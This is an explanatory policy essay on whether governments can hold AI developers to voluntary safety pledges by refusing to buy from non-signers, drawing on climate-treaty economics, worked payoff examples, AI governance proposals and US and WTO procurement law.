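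## When does penalising outsiders hold an agreement together?

A penalty on outsiders can hold an agreement together if staying out leaves a developer worse off than joining, and if whoever imposes the penalty is prepared to keep imposing it. If a government would exclude a developer whether or not the developer signed a safety pledge, even a severe exclusion gives the developer no extra reason to sign.

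Economists developed most of this theory for environmental treaties. Countries that share an atmosphere are in a similar position to developers that want to avoid an AI disaster. Each gains if the others take care, and each saves money by taking less care itself.

### Free riding

Free riding means enjoying a benefit without helping to pay for it. If one developer spends heavily to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons, everyone is safer, including competitors that spent nothing. The developer can't charge them for this benefit or withhold it from them.

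In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the economist William Nordhaus quotes the philosopher David Hume's 1739 description of free-riding. Hume argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand people can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

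A law can make everyone within a country contribute, but no authority can make countries do so. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that countries keep to it because it suits them. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled which treaties could be self-enforcing.

*Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreement*, a later study that builds on Barrett's model, states the test in two parts. No member would gain by leaving, and no outsider would gain by joining, if everyone else's membership stayed the same. Barrett found that when many countries share a resource, a treaty that passes this test can do little better than no treaty at all.

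### Six firms and one pledge

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose six firms are considering the same safety pledge. Each firm that keeps it bears a cost of 5 and makes all six firms, including itself, better off by 2, perhaps because a disaster at one company would lead governments to restrict them all.

If all six firms keep the pledge, each gets 12 in benefits and gives up 5, for a net gain of 7. A firm that quits while the other five carry on gets 10 and gives up nothing. It loses the 2 in benefits it got from its own care but saves 5, so it is better off by 3.

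In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) used payoffs of this form and assumed that members decide jointly what to do. If keeping the pledge would leave them worse off as a group, they drop it. The table applies that assumption to the six firms.

| Firms in the pact | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | Yes |
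| 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 8 | No |
| 6 | 7 | – | 10 | No |

In a pact of three, each member gets 1. If one leaves, the other two would each lose 1 by carrying on, so they abandon the pact and the leaver gets 0. An outsider gets 6 and would get only 3 as the fourth member, so it stays out. The pact therefore passes both parts of the test.

A pact of four fails because one member can now leave without making the pact collapse. The other three still find the pledge worth keeping, so the departing member's payoff rises from 3 to 6.

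The stable pact gives the six firms a total payoff of 21, half of the 42 they would get if everyone kept the pledge. It is also fragile, because if two of its members were certain to keep the pledge whatever happened, the third could leave and get 4 instead of 1. A developer that promises to be careful regardless of what its competitors do may make the world safer, but it also makes free riding less risky for them.

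Barrett proved that the size of the largest pact that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, and that it falls as the gains from cooperation rise. Suppose the pledge were worth only 0.9 to each firm instead of 2. With all six in, each would get 0.4. If one left, the other five would lose money by continuing, so the pact would collapse. No firm would therefore want to leave, and all six would cooperate, but they would gain only 2.4 between them.

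### Adding a penalty

Suppose each firm also earns 10 from equal-sized public buyers. A share *q* of these buyers will exclude a firm if it does not sign the pledge, and a share *r* will exclude it even if it signs.

Signing and keeping the pledge costs the firm a net 3 (the 5 it spends minus its own benefit of 2) and changes its public income by 10(*q* − *r*). Once three others have signed, joining therefore pays only if *q* exceeds *r* by more than 30 percentage points.

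| Situation | *q* | *r* | Gain or loss from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the buyers exclude only non-signers | 50% | 0% | +2 |
| Half the buyers exclude the firm whatever it signs | 50% | 50% | −3 |
| Half the buyers exclude the firm because of what it pledged | 0% | 50% | −8 |
| All buyers exclude non-signers, but the firm's public sales are only 1 | 100% | 0% | −2 |

In the first case the full pact of six holds. Each signer gets 7 from the pledge and 10 from public sales, for a total of 17. A firm that left would get 10 from the others' care but only 5 from public sales, for a total of 15.

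The second case resembles the security bans on DeepSeek. The firm loses 5 in sales, as non-signers do in the first case, but the loss doesn't affect whether it signs, because signing would not recover any of those sales.

In the third case, exclusion makes free riding more attractive, because a developer that might have signed for a small reward would now lose half its public sales by signing, as well as having to pay for the precautions. This case resembles the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, although that dispute was over limits on how the company's AI could be used, not a safety pledge.

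In the last case, the penalty fails even though every public buyer cooperates, because the firm saves 3 by staying out and loses only 1. A developer such as DeepSeek, which gives its models away and sells little to foreign governments, is close to this position.

### Four conditions

The same calculation works for other firms if their own public income replaces the 10. For an outsider penalty to work, four things have to be true:

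1. The penalty is contingent on the pledge. Buyers exclude a firm that stays out and readmit it once it joins and complies.
2. The penalty is large enough. A firm with public sales of 3 or less won't sign to protect them, even if every buyer takes part.
3. Enough buyers apply it. A firm with public sales of 10 needs to face exclusion by more than 30% of its buyers, while a firm with sales of 4 needs to face exclusion by more than 75%.
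4. The threat is credible, because excluding the firm is worth it to the buyer. Otherwise buyers will make exceptions, and firms will expect them to.

The first condition requires buyers to check whether signers comply, because a firm that signs, keeps its public customers and secretly ignores the pledge does better than anyone else. If 10% of buyers wrongly exclude firms that have complied, *r* is 10% and the penalty on outsiders has to be correspondingly larger.

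The size of the penalty also limits how strict a pledge can be. Signing a pledge twice as strict might cost a firm 10 and give every firm, including the signer, 4, for a net cost of 6. Joining would then pay only if *q* exceeded *r* by more than 60 points. With a pledge four times as strict, the net cost would be 12, more than the firm's entire public income, so no purchasing ban could make firms join, even though all six would be much better off if everyone kept the pledge.

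Competition can further raise the cost of signing. Bourany (2024) notes that when one country taxes carbon, some production and emissions move to other countries, which strengthens the incentive to free ride. Similarly, if precautions delay a developer's next model and it loses private sales worth 2 to its rivals, signing costs it 5 instead of 3.

Governments can also make the pledge cheaper. If they covered 2 of the original cost of 5, perhaps by providing free safety tests, the required gap between *q* and *r* would fall from 30 points to 10.

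### Barrett on sanctions

Punishing members that cheat does little good if they can avoid the punishment by leaving. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) points out that a country may withdraw from a treaty after giving notice, and is then no longer bound by it. Keeping countries in a treaty is therefore harder than stopping members from cheating. The most a member can gain by cheating is what it would gain by leaving, so a penalty that deters it from leaving should also deter it from cheating.

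That reasoning only partly applies to AI developers. A firm that withdraws from a pledge does so openly, but one that skips its safety tests may be able to hide it. A penalty that deters firms from withdrawing will therefore deter them from skipping tests only if buyers would find out.

Without sanctions, each country prefers to stay out of a treaty whatever the others do. Barrett, citing a 1997 paper, explains that with sanctions each country prefers to join if enough others have. Members impose the sanctions, so an outsider loses little when the treaty has two members and a lot when most of its trading partners belong.

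In the six-firm example, half the buyers excluded non-signers from the start, so even the first firm gained by signing. Real agencies might wait until they had a choice of suppliers. If they exclude non-signers only after three firms have signed, a firm that signs alone loses 3 and gets no advantage over its rivals. But a firm that stays out when all the others have signed loses public sales worth 5. The situation can therefore be stable with no signers or with all six.

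The stable pact of three can then serve as a starting point. Its members gain 1 each without help from buyers, and their signatures trigger the exclusions. Each remaining firm would get 11 by staying out and 13 by joining, so the pact can grow to six.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that a penalty has to be both severe and credible, and that severe penalties tend to be less credible. The penalty in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, looked severe but had no force. A country that emitted 100 tonnes over its limit was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to impose this penalty on itself, and it could demand a generous limit for that next period as a condition of taking part.

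Barrett contrasts this with a dispute over American steel tariffs, in which the European Union controlled the penalty and had good reason to use it. The World Trade Organization ruled against the tariffs, which allowed the EU to retaliate. The EU chose products including citrus fruit from Florida, a crucial state in the coming presidential election. The United States dropped its tariffs shortly before the retaliation was due to begin in December 2003.

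Penalties can also weaken an agreement's obligations. Barrett warns that countries facing stronger enforcement may insist on easier obligations to avoid penalties. A developer that would lose customers for breaking a pledge has the same reason to argue for a vague pledge.

### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful example of penalising outsiders is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty's section on trade with non-members, barred members from importing the first group of controlled chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and from exporting them to non-members starting in 1993. Later amendments added more chemicals.

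A separate rule gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join the treaty. The Montreal Protocol normally let a country subtract its exports when calculating how much of a chemical it had consumed. From 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-members, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), so those exports counted against its own limit.

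The penalty depended on conduct as well as membership. Members could exempt a country that had not joined if they found that it fully complied with the controls and it had supplied the data to show this. A country with political reasons for not signing could therefore avoid the trade ban by cutting its use of the chemicals.

Barrett argues in the 2008 article that countries believed the threat because the trade ban also protected the members. If members had cut production while continuing to trade with everyone, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty, and the members would have lost industry without saving the ozone layer. Barrett reports that members never had to carry out the threat. When Russia looked likely to break the rules, the other members threatened to restrict its trade, and that threat also worked.

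DeSombre (2000) reports in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that the protocol had 170 member states by 2000. It is hard to say how many joined because of the trade ban. Rich countries also paid developing countries' compliance costs, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. The American manufacturer DuPont had announced in 1986 that substitutes for the main CFCs could be available within five years, and companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones.

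Brack, who wrote a book about trade and the protocol, found that the people who negotiated the ban disagreed about its main aim. Some thought it was to increase membership, while others thought it was to stop industry from moving abroad and that the extra members were a side effect. The treaty is good evidence that penalising outsiders can work when the alternative is affordable and those enforcing the penalty benefit from it, but it is weaker evidence for cases where neither is true.

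Supporters of other treaties have nevertheless drawn on it. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note written for the negotiations on plastic pollution, presents trade rules of this kind as a way to encourage countries to join and to stop them from free riding. It also discusses the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste.

A purchasing ban is narrower than the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which stopped outsiders from buying the chemicals as well as selling them, and so threatened their supplies. An agency that refuses to buy a developer's model does not restrict the chips the developer needs. Huawei's experience suggests that this difference matters, since American export controls hurt it far more than the loss of federal customers did.

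### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested how large a penalty a climate agreement would need. Each member of the proposed club would charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would join under each of 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

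With no tariff, no region joined. When Nordhaus started the model with the countries that had made binding commitments under Kyoto, and gave it no penalties, that group fell apart too. With tariffs, the outcome depended on how much the club demanded:

- At a carbon price of $12.50 or $25 a tonne, every region joined once the tariff reached about 2% or 3%.
- At $50, a tariff of 5% or more achieved over 90% of the possible gains.
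- At $100, the club achieved little except at the highest tariffs tested, which went up to 10%.

At medium tariffs, a target carbon price of $100 produced a lower global average price than a target of $50. The cost of membership rose steeply with the carbon price, but the cost of a given tariff did not, so most regions preferred to pay the tariff. A very strict safety pledge could fail in the same way, by driving away developers that would have kept a moderate one.

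Nordhaus's results depend heavily on a feature of tariffs that purchasing bans lack. A small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, partly because foreign sellers lower their prices. In his model, a 1% American tariff on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1% and lowers Chinese income by 0.018%.

In Nordhaus's example, if other rich countries had joined the agreement and there were no tariffs, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Most of that advantage, $36.7 billion, comes from what it would gain by imposing tariffs on the remaining outsiders. If membership only spared it from other countries' tariffs, it would still join, but its advantage would fall to $7.4 billion.

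Unlike a country that imposes a tariff, an agency that excludes a developer collects no revenue, and it may have to accept a worse or more expensive product. The success of low tariffs in Nordhaus's model is therefore a poor guide to how easily governments could enforce a pledge through purchasing.

The choice between taxing products and penalising countries has a close parallel in AI. Many economists favoured charging importers only for the carbon emitted in making each product. Nordhaus found that this did little to encourage membership, since most emissions come from things that countries don't export. The United States sells less than 1% of its electricity abroad, so such a charge would barely affect its coal power stations. If an agency checked only the AI model it was buying, the developer would likewise be free to take risks with all its other models. Buyers would have to consider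 the developer's conduct in general to encourage a pledge about it.

Nordhaus presented the club as an extended example, not a specific proposal, and assumed that outsiders would not retaliate and that countries would amend trade law to permit the tariffs. Later research has found that the results change with the assumptions. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) modelled two groups of countries that differed in their fuel needs and exposure to climate damage. Threatening outsiders with a trade embargo sometimes stabilised a global agreement, but in other cases it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

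Iverson (2024) modelled an agreement that asked less of some members. Countries in a second tier could avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. In the stable version, only the United States and the European Union were in the first tier. The world cut emissions four and a half times as much as it would without cooperation, though this was only a third of the ideal amount. The first tier had an extra reason to raise its carbon price, because each increase forced the second tier to raise its own.

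A safety pledge could have tiers too, with lighter duties for developers whose models are less capable. But a developer in the lower tier might still cause a disaster by itself, so taking half the precautions might bring much less than half the benefit.

### Should outsiders face a penalty at all?

One model of AI development supports punishing only those developers that break a promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers racing to build a valuable AI system. In each round, a developer can take precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them. A developer that wins by skipping them may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains.

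The simulation follows a population of 100 developers that copy whichever strategies have earned the most. Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast. The best policy then depends on the risk:

- If the chance of disaster is below about 33%, the developers are better off as a group taking the risk, and they take it.
- Between about 33% and 78%, they would be better off if everyone were careful, but reckless strategies tend to spread.
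- Above about 78%, careful strategies win without any help.

Han and colleagues first let developers punish anyone who acted unsafely by slowing them down. When punishment was effective and put little burden on the punisher, it also suppressed risk-taking when the risk was low and the group would have gained from speed. Regulators could avoid this if they knew the true risk in advance, but with a new technology they often don't.

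In the alternative version, two developers can agree beforehand to be safe. A developer that commits and then breaks its promise faces punishment from its partner or an outside institution, but one that openly refuses to commit does not. This arrangement preserved risk-taking where it was worthwhile and reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle range, compared with punishment alone. It worked less well when punishment was weak, because more developers promised to be safe and then cheated.

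Outsiders face a disadvantage in this model, even though nobody punishes them. Developers using the most successful committed strategy take precautions only when their partner also commits. A developer that refuses to commit therefore never gets a slow, careful rival to exploit.

That threat is harder to make in a larger group. In the six-firm example, members can't protect each other without also protecting an outsider, because their precautions benefit everyone. If buyers punished only broken pledges, an outsider would still save 3 by not signing, and the pact would stay at three firms. Han and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for larger groups, but they left group commitments to future work.

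The model also leaves out harm to the public, which safety pledges are mostly meant to prevent. In the model, a disaster only makes the reckless developer lose its winnings. If a disaster could also kill people who had no part in the race, the level of risk worth accepting would be much lower, and letting developers opt out would look less attractive. The warning about over-regulation still applies to pledges that require expensive precautions against small risks, and penalising a developer for refusing such a pledge could do more harm than good.

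### Firms and purchasing are different

Barrett warned in the 1998 paper against applying the theory of treaties directly to companies. Where the law allows firms to cooperate, they can sign a contract and ask a court to enforce it, so the agreement does not have to be self-enforcing. Where cooperation is illegal, firms may be unable to negotiate openly, which makes it less reasonable to assume that members decide jointly.

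A government can also pass a law that binds the developers within its borders. Penalties for staying outside an agreement would be most useful against developers it cannot regulate, but those are often foreign companies that sell very little to the government. The developers that a purchasing ban could hurt most are therefore often the ones the government could regulate instead.

With a purchasing ban, the buyers impose the penalty, so the signers do not have to punish anyone. In one respect this is an advantage over a treaty. Signers may also gain business, because agencies will need to buy from someone else, and this gives signers a commercial reason to support enforcement.

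Purchasing exclusions may give signers a reason to keep other firms out. Suppose three of the six firms have signed and every public buyer excludes the rest. The outsiders' sales of 30 go to the signers, who gain 10 each. If a fourth firm signs, only 20 is left to divide among four, so each of the original three loses 5 in sales and gains just 2 from the newcomer's precautions. They would be better off keeping it out, perhaps by adding requirements it can't meet. Existing signers should therefore not control who may join.

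Buyers also have a free-riding problem. *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* (2006) argues that enforcing a treaty benefits all its members, which makes it hard to get anyone to do it. An agency that gives up the best available model bears the whole loss, while everyone shares the benefit if the developer decides to sign. Each agency would like an exception for itself while the others exclude the developer.

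A central order can overcome this problem within one government if exceptions are rare, but the problem remains between governments. If the United States excluded a developer and Japan did not, Japan would benefit from any improvement in the developer's conduct and might also get a discount.

Excluding non-signatories also costs buyers more when few developers have signed. If only one of six firms has signed, it has no competitors for the contract and can set its own price, whereas five signatories would still compete with each other. The threat of exclusion is therefore least credible at the beginning, when a pledge has few members and most needs support.

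Enforcement also depends on what the pledge covers. Purchasing officers would probably enforce a promise to protect models against hijacking without much prompting, since their own office would suffer if the supplier broke it. But they would need instructions from someone responsible for the public as a whole before they enforced a promise to withhold models that could help make biological weapons.

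## What would a penalty for refusing a safety pledge look like, and is it lawful?

A government could probably lawfully refuse to buy AI from developers that have made no safety pledge. In the United States, the legally safest way would be for Congress to pass a general rule that any developer can satisfy. The legal risk grows as the rule extends beyond the models agencies buy to how developers run the rest of their business.

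No government has a rule that penalises AI developers for refusing a safety pledge. Most published plans for penalising those who stay out of AI agreements would instead restrict trade with whole countries.

### Plans that penalise countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would have to regulate its developers to an agreed standard, for example by licensing anyone who trains a very large model. Certified countries would ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

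If Brazil had no certificate, a Brazilian developer could not sell its chatbot in certified countries, however careful the company was. A Brazilian factory that used the chatbot to design car parts might lose its export customers too. The factory's owners would have a reason to press their government to regulate AI, even if they had no interest in AI safety.

Trager and colleagues also suggest that a country should have to enforce the import ban to keep its own certificate. This is a good way to deter free-riding among buyers, since a country that exempted itself would lose access to the other members' markets. It could also make the agreement fragile, because if one important market left, others might stop enforcing the ban.

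The plan borrows from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and can bar the airlines of a country that doesn't. Officials can enforce such a ban by turning aircraft away at airports, but a customs officer cannot tell whether someone designed a car part with an uncertified chatbot. A ban on AI services would therefore be much easier to enforce than a ban on goods made with AI.

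Trager and colleagues argue that trade penalties work, citing research by Hoffman and others, who found in 2022 that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. But many of those treaties were themselves about trade or finance, so their success is weak evidence of what happens when governments attach a trade penalty to a safety treaty.

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have designed a harsher agreement for middle powers, meaning countries that cannot compete with the United States or China in AI. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It would take effect once its members together had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, a threshold the European Union and India could roughly meet together.

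Members would restrict imports of AI services from non-members and exports of AI hardware and software to them. If a non-member pursued more dangerous research, members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan honest about what it would take, but sees no way the American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. The plan's designers partly agree. They warn that a superpower might accept even total isolation if it believed it was close to superintelligence, so the agreement would have to start early.

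The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while countries that stay out could face export controls on chips, economic sanctions and visa bans.

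*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would likewise deny outsiders access to technology that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Like the Montreal Protocol, these measures restrict what outsiders can obtain, so they would hurt outsiders more than a refusal to buy from them would.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty with no trade penalty, even though it reviewed proposals made since 2023 and concluded that trade and sharing the benefits of AI were the most promising incentives for joining. The treaty relies instead on audits and on national AI safety institutes that could have a dangerous model's development paused.

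The proposal closest to penalising companies comes from an economics paper, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). Under this proposal, a coalition of democracies would use "digital border measures" against AI agents that lack a safety certificate. Sellers would prove compliance with cryptographic receipts, tamper-evident records of which model version did a task and what it did.

Such a receipt could show that a certified model, not a cheaper substitute, handled a customer's request, but not that the certifier had tested the model well. Border measures would also miss anyone who downloaded an open model and ran it at home. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* acknowledges that open weights have already put much of the potential for harm beyond control.

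| Proposal | Who faces the penalty | What the penalty is | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Uncertified countries and their exporters | Import bans, and possibly export controls on chips | Regulating AI to the agreed standard |
| Middle-powers agreement | Countries outside the agreement | Trade restrictions, then escalating sanctions | Joining and accepting verification |
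| Scher and colleagues | Countries outside a US–Chinese coalition | Export controls, sanctions and visa bans | Joining and accepting limits on training |
| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | Sellers of uncertified AI agents | Loss of access to democracies' markets | Certification and verifiable records |

The exclusions of DeepSeek and Anthropic, by contrast, target individual companies. A penalty on a country gives a single developer little reason to improve, because no company can enact its country's laws. But a country-level penalty can affect developers that sell nothing abroad, since their government can regulate everyone within its borders. A penalty on companies is easier to start, because one government can impose it alone by changing what it buys.

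### A purchasing rule

Imagine a rule under which agencies may buy an advanced AI model, or a product that runs on one, only if the model's developer meets three conditions:

1. It has published a safety framework that names the severe risks it tests for and commits it to a specific response if a model fails.
2. It lets outside evaluators test its models before release, and lets an auditor check whether it followed the framework.
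3. It has not weakened the framework without giving 60 days' public notice and its reasons.

The government would have to set minimum contents for the framework, or a developer could satisfy the first condition with a one-page statement of good intentions. The third condition would still let a developer weaken its framework, but officials could use the notice period to decide whether the weaker version still met the minimum.

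The word "advanced" also needs a definition. Laws and proposals usually set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, while proposed treaties have used thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶.

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1. A purchasing rule with the European or Californian threshold would therefore not have covered the model that prompted most of the bans. A better rule would cover any model that exceeds the threshold or performs as well as models that do.

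Purchasing officers should not have to judge whether a developer qualifies. A central office could keep a list of those that do, and agencies would check it before buying. Scholefield and colleagues report a sensible division of labour from earlier research, in which public institutes with security clearances would run the tests that need deep access to a model, such as tests of whether it would help with weapons, and accredited private auditors would check a company's security and management.

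The certificate could not guarantee that a model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute has said its evaluations cannot currently do so, because testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm. An auditor can more easily check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and acted on the results.

The certifying office would also need some independence from the government that buys the models. The Pentagon has already used its purchasing power against a developer that kept safety limits, and a later administration could rewrite the minimum contents of a pledge to forbid such limits. If several countries accepted each other's certificates, a developer that lost one government's approval for political reasons could still qualify elsewhere.

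If an auditor found that a company had released a model without a test its framework required, the office would tell the company which commitment it had broken and give it 60 days to run the test or dispute the finding. If the company did neither, agencies would stop placing new orders. The company would return to the list within 30 days of passing the check. Agencies could keep using models they already had unless the test revealed a danger to the agencies, so a missed deadline alone wouldn't force them into an expensive changeover.

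This process is too lenient for a company that hides a breach, since it could skip its tests until someone caught it and then run them at no extra cost. In the six-firm example, a firm that skipped its precautions gained 3. If it has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, it must expect to lose more than 12 when caught, or cheating will still be profitable on average. For a firm that sells 10 a year to public buyers, that means a suspension of more than 14 months. Concealment should therefore carry a fixed suspension, while a developer that admits a mistake and corrects it should be able to return quickly.

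**Open weights.** When an American cloud company sells agencies access to DeepSeek's R1, the rule has to specify whose pledge is required. If the cloud company's pledge is enough, the company could test R1, add filters and take responsibility for the result. Agencies would get a safer service, but DeepSeek would have no reason to pledge anything.

If the original developer's pledge counts, agencies can't use the model until DeepSeek qualifies. This is the better choice for a rule meant to influence developers, though it would have little effect on DeepSeek. It would matter more to an open developer that sells, or hopes to sell, hosted services to Western governments.

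An open developer's framework must also differ, because the developer cannot withdraw a model after release. The useful tests come before release, and evaluators should try to remove the safeguards by retraining the model. For products built on other models, the rule could follow the narrower reading of the DeepSeek order and cover only those that contain the original weights or weights derived from them.

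### Can a law single out a company?

The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. Kaspersky and Huawei each argued that Congress had passed one against it, and both lost.

In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Tatel (2018) explained that a law is a bill of attainder if it singles someone out and punishes them. The government conceded that the law singled out Kaspersky, because it named the company. To decide whether a burden is a punishment, courts ask whether it resembles historical punishments, whether it reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress intended to punish. The second question usually matters most. A law fails that test if the burden is so excessive that the official purpose is not believable.

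The D.C. Circuit found the ban on federal use of Kaspersky's software "prophylactic, not punitive". Congress was protecting federal computers from a company that the Russian government might exploit, and everyone else could still buy the software. Kaspersky suggested milder measures, such as a ban with an expiry date or one that would end if the company stopped operating in Russia. The court answered that each would either protect the government less or do little to reduce the burden on Kaspersky.

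Kaspersky also complained that Congress should have passed a general law on cybersecurity firms with Russian ties. The court held that Congress could deal with the most urgent threat first.

Tatel says a law is less burdensome if, among other things, the affected party can end the burden by correcting its conduct. The opinion cites a 1984 Supreme Court case about a law that denied federal student aid to men who had not registered for the military draft. The Court upheld the law partly because a student could register late and then receive the aid. A purchasing rule that readmits developers once they comply works the same way, so offering readmission makes the penalty easier to defend in court as well as more effective.

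Huawei sued over section 889 on 6 March 2019, according to Legal Sidebar's *Huawei v. United States* (2019), a note by Congress's research service. Its complaint was stronger than Kaspersky's in one respect, because section 889 also applies to contractors' unrelated work. Judge Mazzant (2020) upheld the law anyway in *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. et al v. United States of America*. Like the D.C. Circuit, the court viewed the government as a customer choosing to buy elsewhere. Contractors might well avoid Huawei's products as a result, but the court did not treat that indirect effect as a ban on Huawei's trade.

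Mazzant contrasted section 889 with a New York law that a federal appeals court had struck down. A power company, Consolidated Edison, had kept using a generator it knew was defective, and an outage followed. The state legislature declared the company at fault and barred it from passing the cost of the outage on to its customers. The law punished the company for one past event, whereas section 889 makes no finding that Huawei did anything wrong.

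A law that barred DeepSeek by name for breaking its December 2024 pledge would look uncomfortably like New York's law. Legislators could avoid that resemblance by setting conditions for every developer, even if DeepSeek were the only one to fail them at first. Officials would then decide who met the conditions, and the ban on bills of attainder restricts legislatures, not officials applying a general law. A rejected developer could still claim that officials had treated it unfairly, so the law should guarantee notice, reasons for the decision and an appeal.

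### Is the government buying or regulating?

Both court cases involved a government that wanted to protect its own computers. A safety-pledge rule would mostly protect other people, by using the government's money to change how developers behave. American courts have sometimes refused to treat that kind of spending as ordinary purchasing.

Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously struck the policy down. The state was adding its own punishment to a system of labour law that Congress had reserved for federal authorities, rather than trying to get better goods or lower prices.

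The Court reached a similar result in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma, because of the military government's abuses. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions and gave the president flexibility to adjust them. The Court held that the state's rule was invalid because it interfered with that flexibility.

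In both cases, the state had acted in an area where Congress had already legislated. Neither case bars states from considering a supplier's conduct. California could probably require a safety framework from its AI suppliers today, but it would be in Wisconsin's position if Congress passed a national AI safety law with its own penalties. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws called for legislation to override many of them, but proposed exempting states' own purchasing. A state rule that singled out Chinese developers because of their government would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, since *Crosby* concerned foreign policy.

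Courts have also limited the conditions a president can place on federal contractors. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies not to contract with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, and the D.C. Circuit held the following year that the order conflicted with labour law. President Biden relied on his power to make purchasing economical and efficient when he required contractors' employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Several appeals courts upheld injunctions against the requirement because they thought its link to purchasing was too weak.

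An executive order on AI safety would invite the same objection. Federal law also lets agencies restrict competition only as far as their own needs require, unless another law authorises more. An agency that uses AI to read official email plainly needs a model that resists hijacking. It is harder to argue that the Department of Labor needs a supplier that would refuse to help with a biological weapon. Congress could settle the matter by authorising conditions that go beyond an agency's own needs.

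Even Congress would have to be careful about requiring a pledge. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may decide what its money pays for, but it generally may not make recipients profess a belief. A rule requiring developers to declare that AI could cause human extinction would run into that problem. Congress would be on much firmer legal ground if it required them to run tests and report the results.

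### Could FASCSA cover a missing pledge?

Agencies might prefer to use FASCSA, which lets them exclude a source without a new law. The D.C. Circuit's reading in Anthropic's case makes this look easier than it used to, because the government no longer has to show a bad motive. But the statute still requires that someone be in a position to "manipulate" a product or do one of the other things it lists, and a developer does not manipulate a product simply by declining to sign a pledge.

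A better argument is that FASCSA refers to the risk that "any person" may interfere with a product, and someone who hijacks an agency's AI agent fits that description. If tests showed that a model was unusually easy to hijack, officials could plausibly call it a supply chain risk, whatever its developer had promised. The argument does not extend to a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen, because that model would be working as designed and would not harm the agency's systems or data.

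The government could therefore use FASCSA to enforce only the part of a safety pledge that protects the buyer, not other people. Even then, it would have to explain why a less intrusive measure would not work, and it could often ask the developer for the missing tests instead.

### Trade law

Trager and colleagues argue that their import bans would be compatible with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which let countries restrict trade to protect life and health if the restriction is necessary and is not disguised protectionism. WTO judges weigh how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade. They then ask whether a milder alternative was reasonably available.

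Trager and colleagues expect the bans to be lawful if they follow an agreed international standard and reduce the risk. A country acting now would have a weaker case because no binding international standard for severe AI risks exists. Evaluators also cannot yet certify that a model is safe, so it would be hard to prove that the ban did much to reduce the risk.

The main WTO agreements largely exempt what governments buy for their own use. A separate Agreement on Government Procurement covers those purchases, and the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia have joined it. China applied in 2007 but has not joined, so it cannot use the agreement to challenge a government that refuses to buy from DeepSeek. France's Mistral does have some protection when it bids for contracts that the agreement covers. Governments are therefore freest to exclude Chinese developers, but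 those developers already sell them less than others do.

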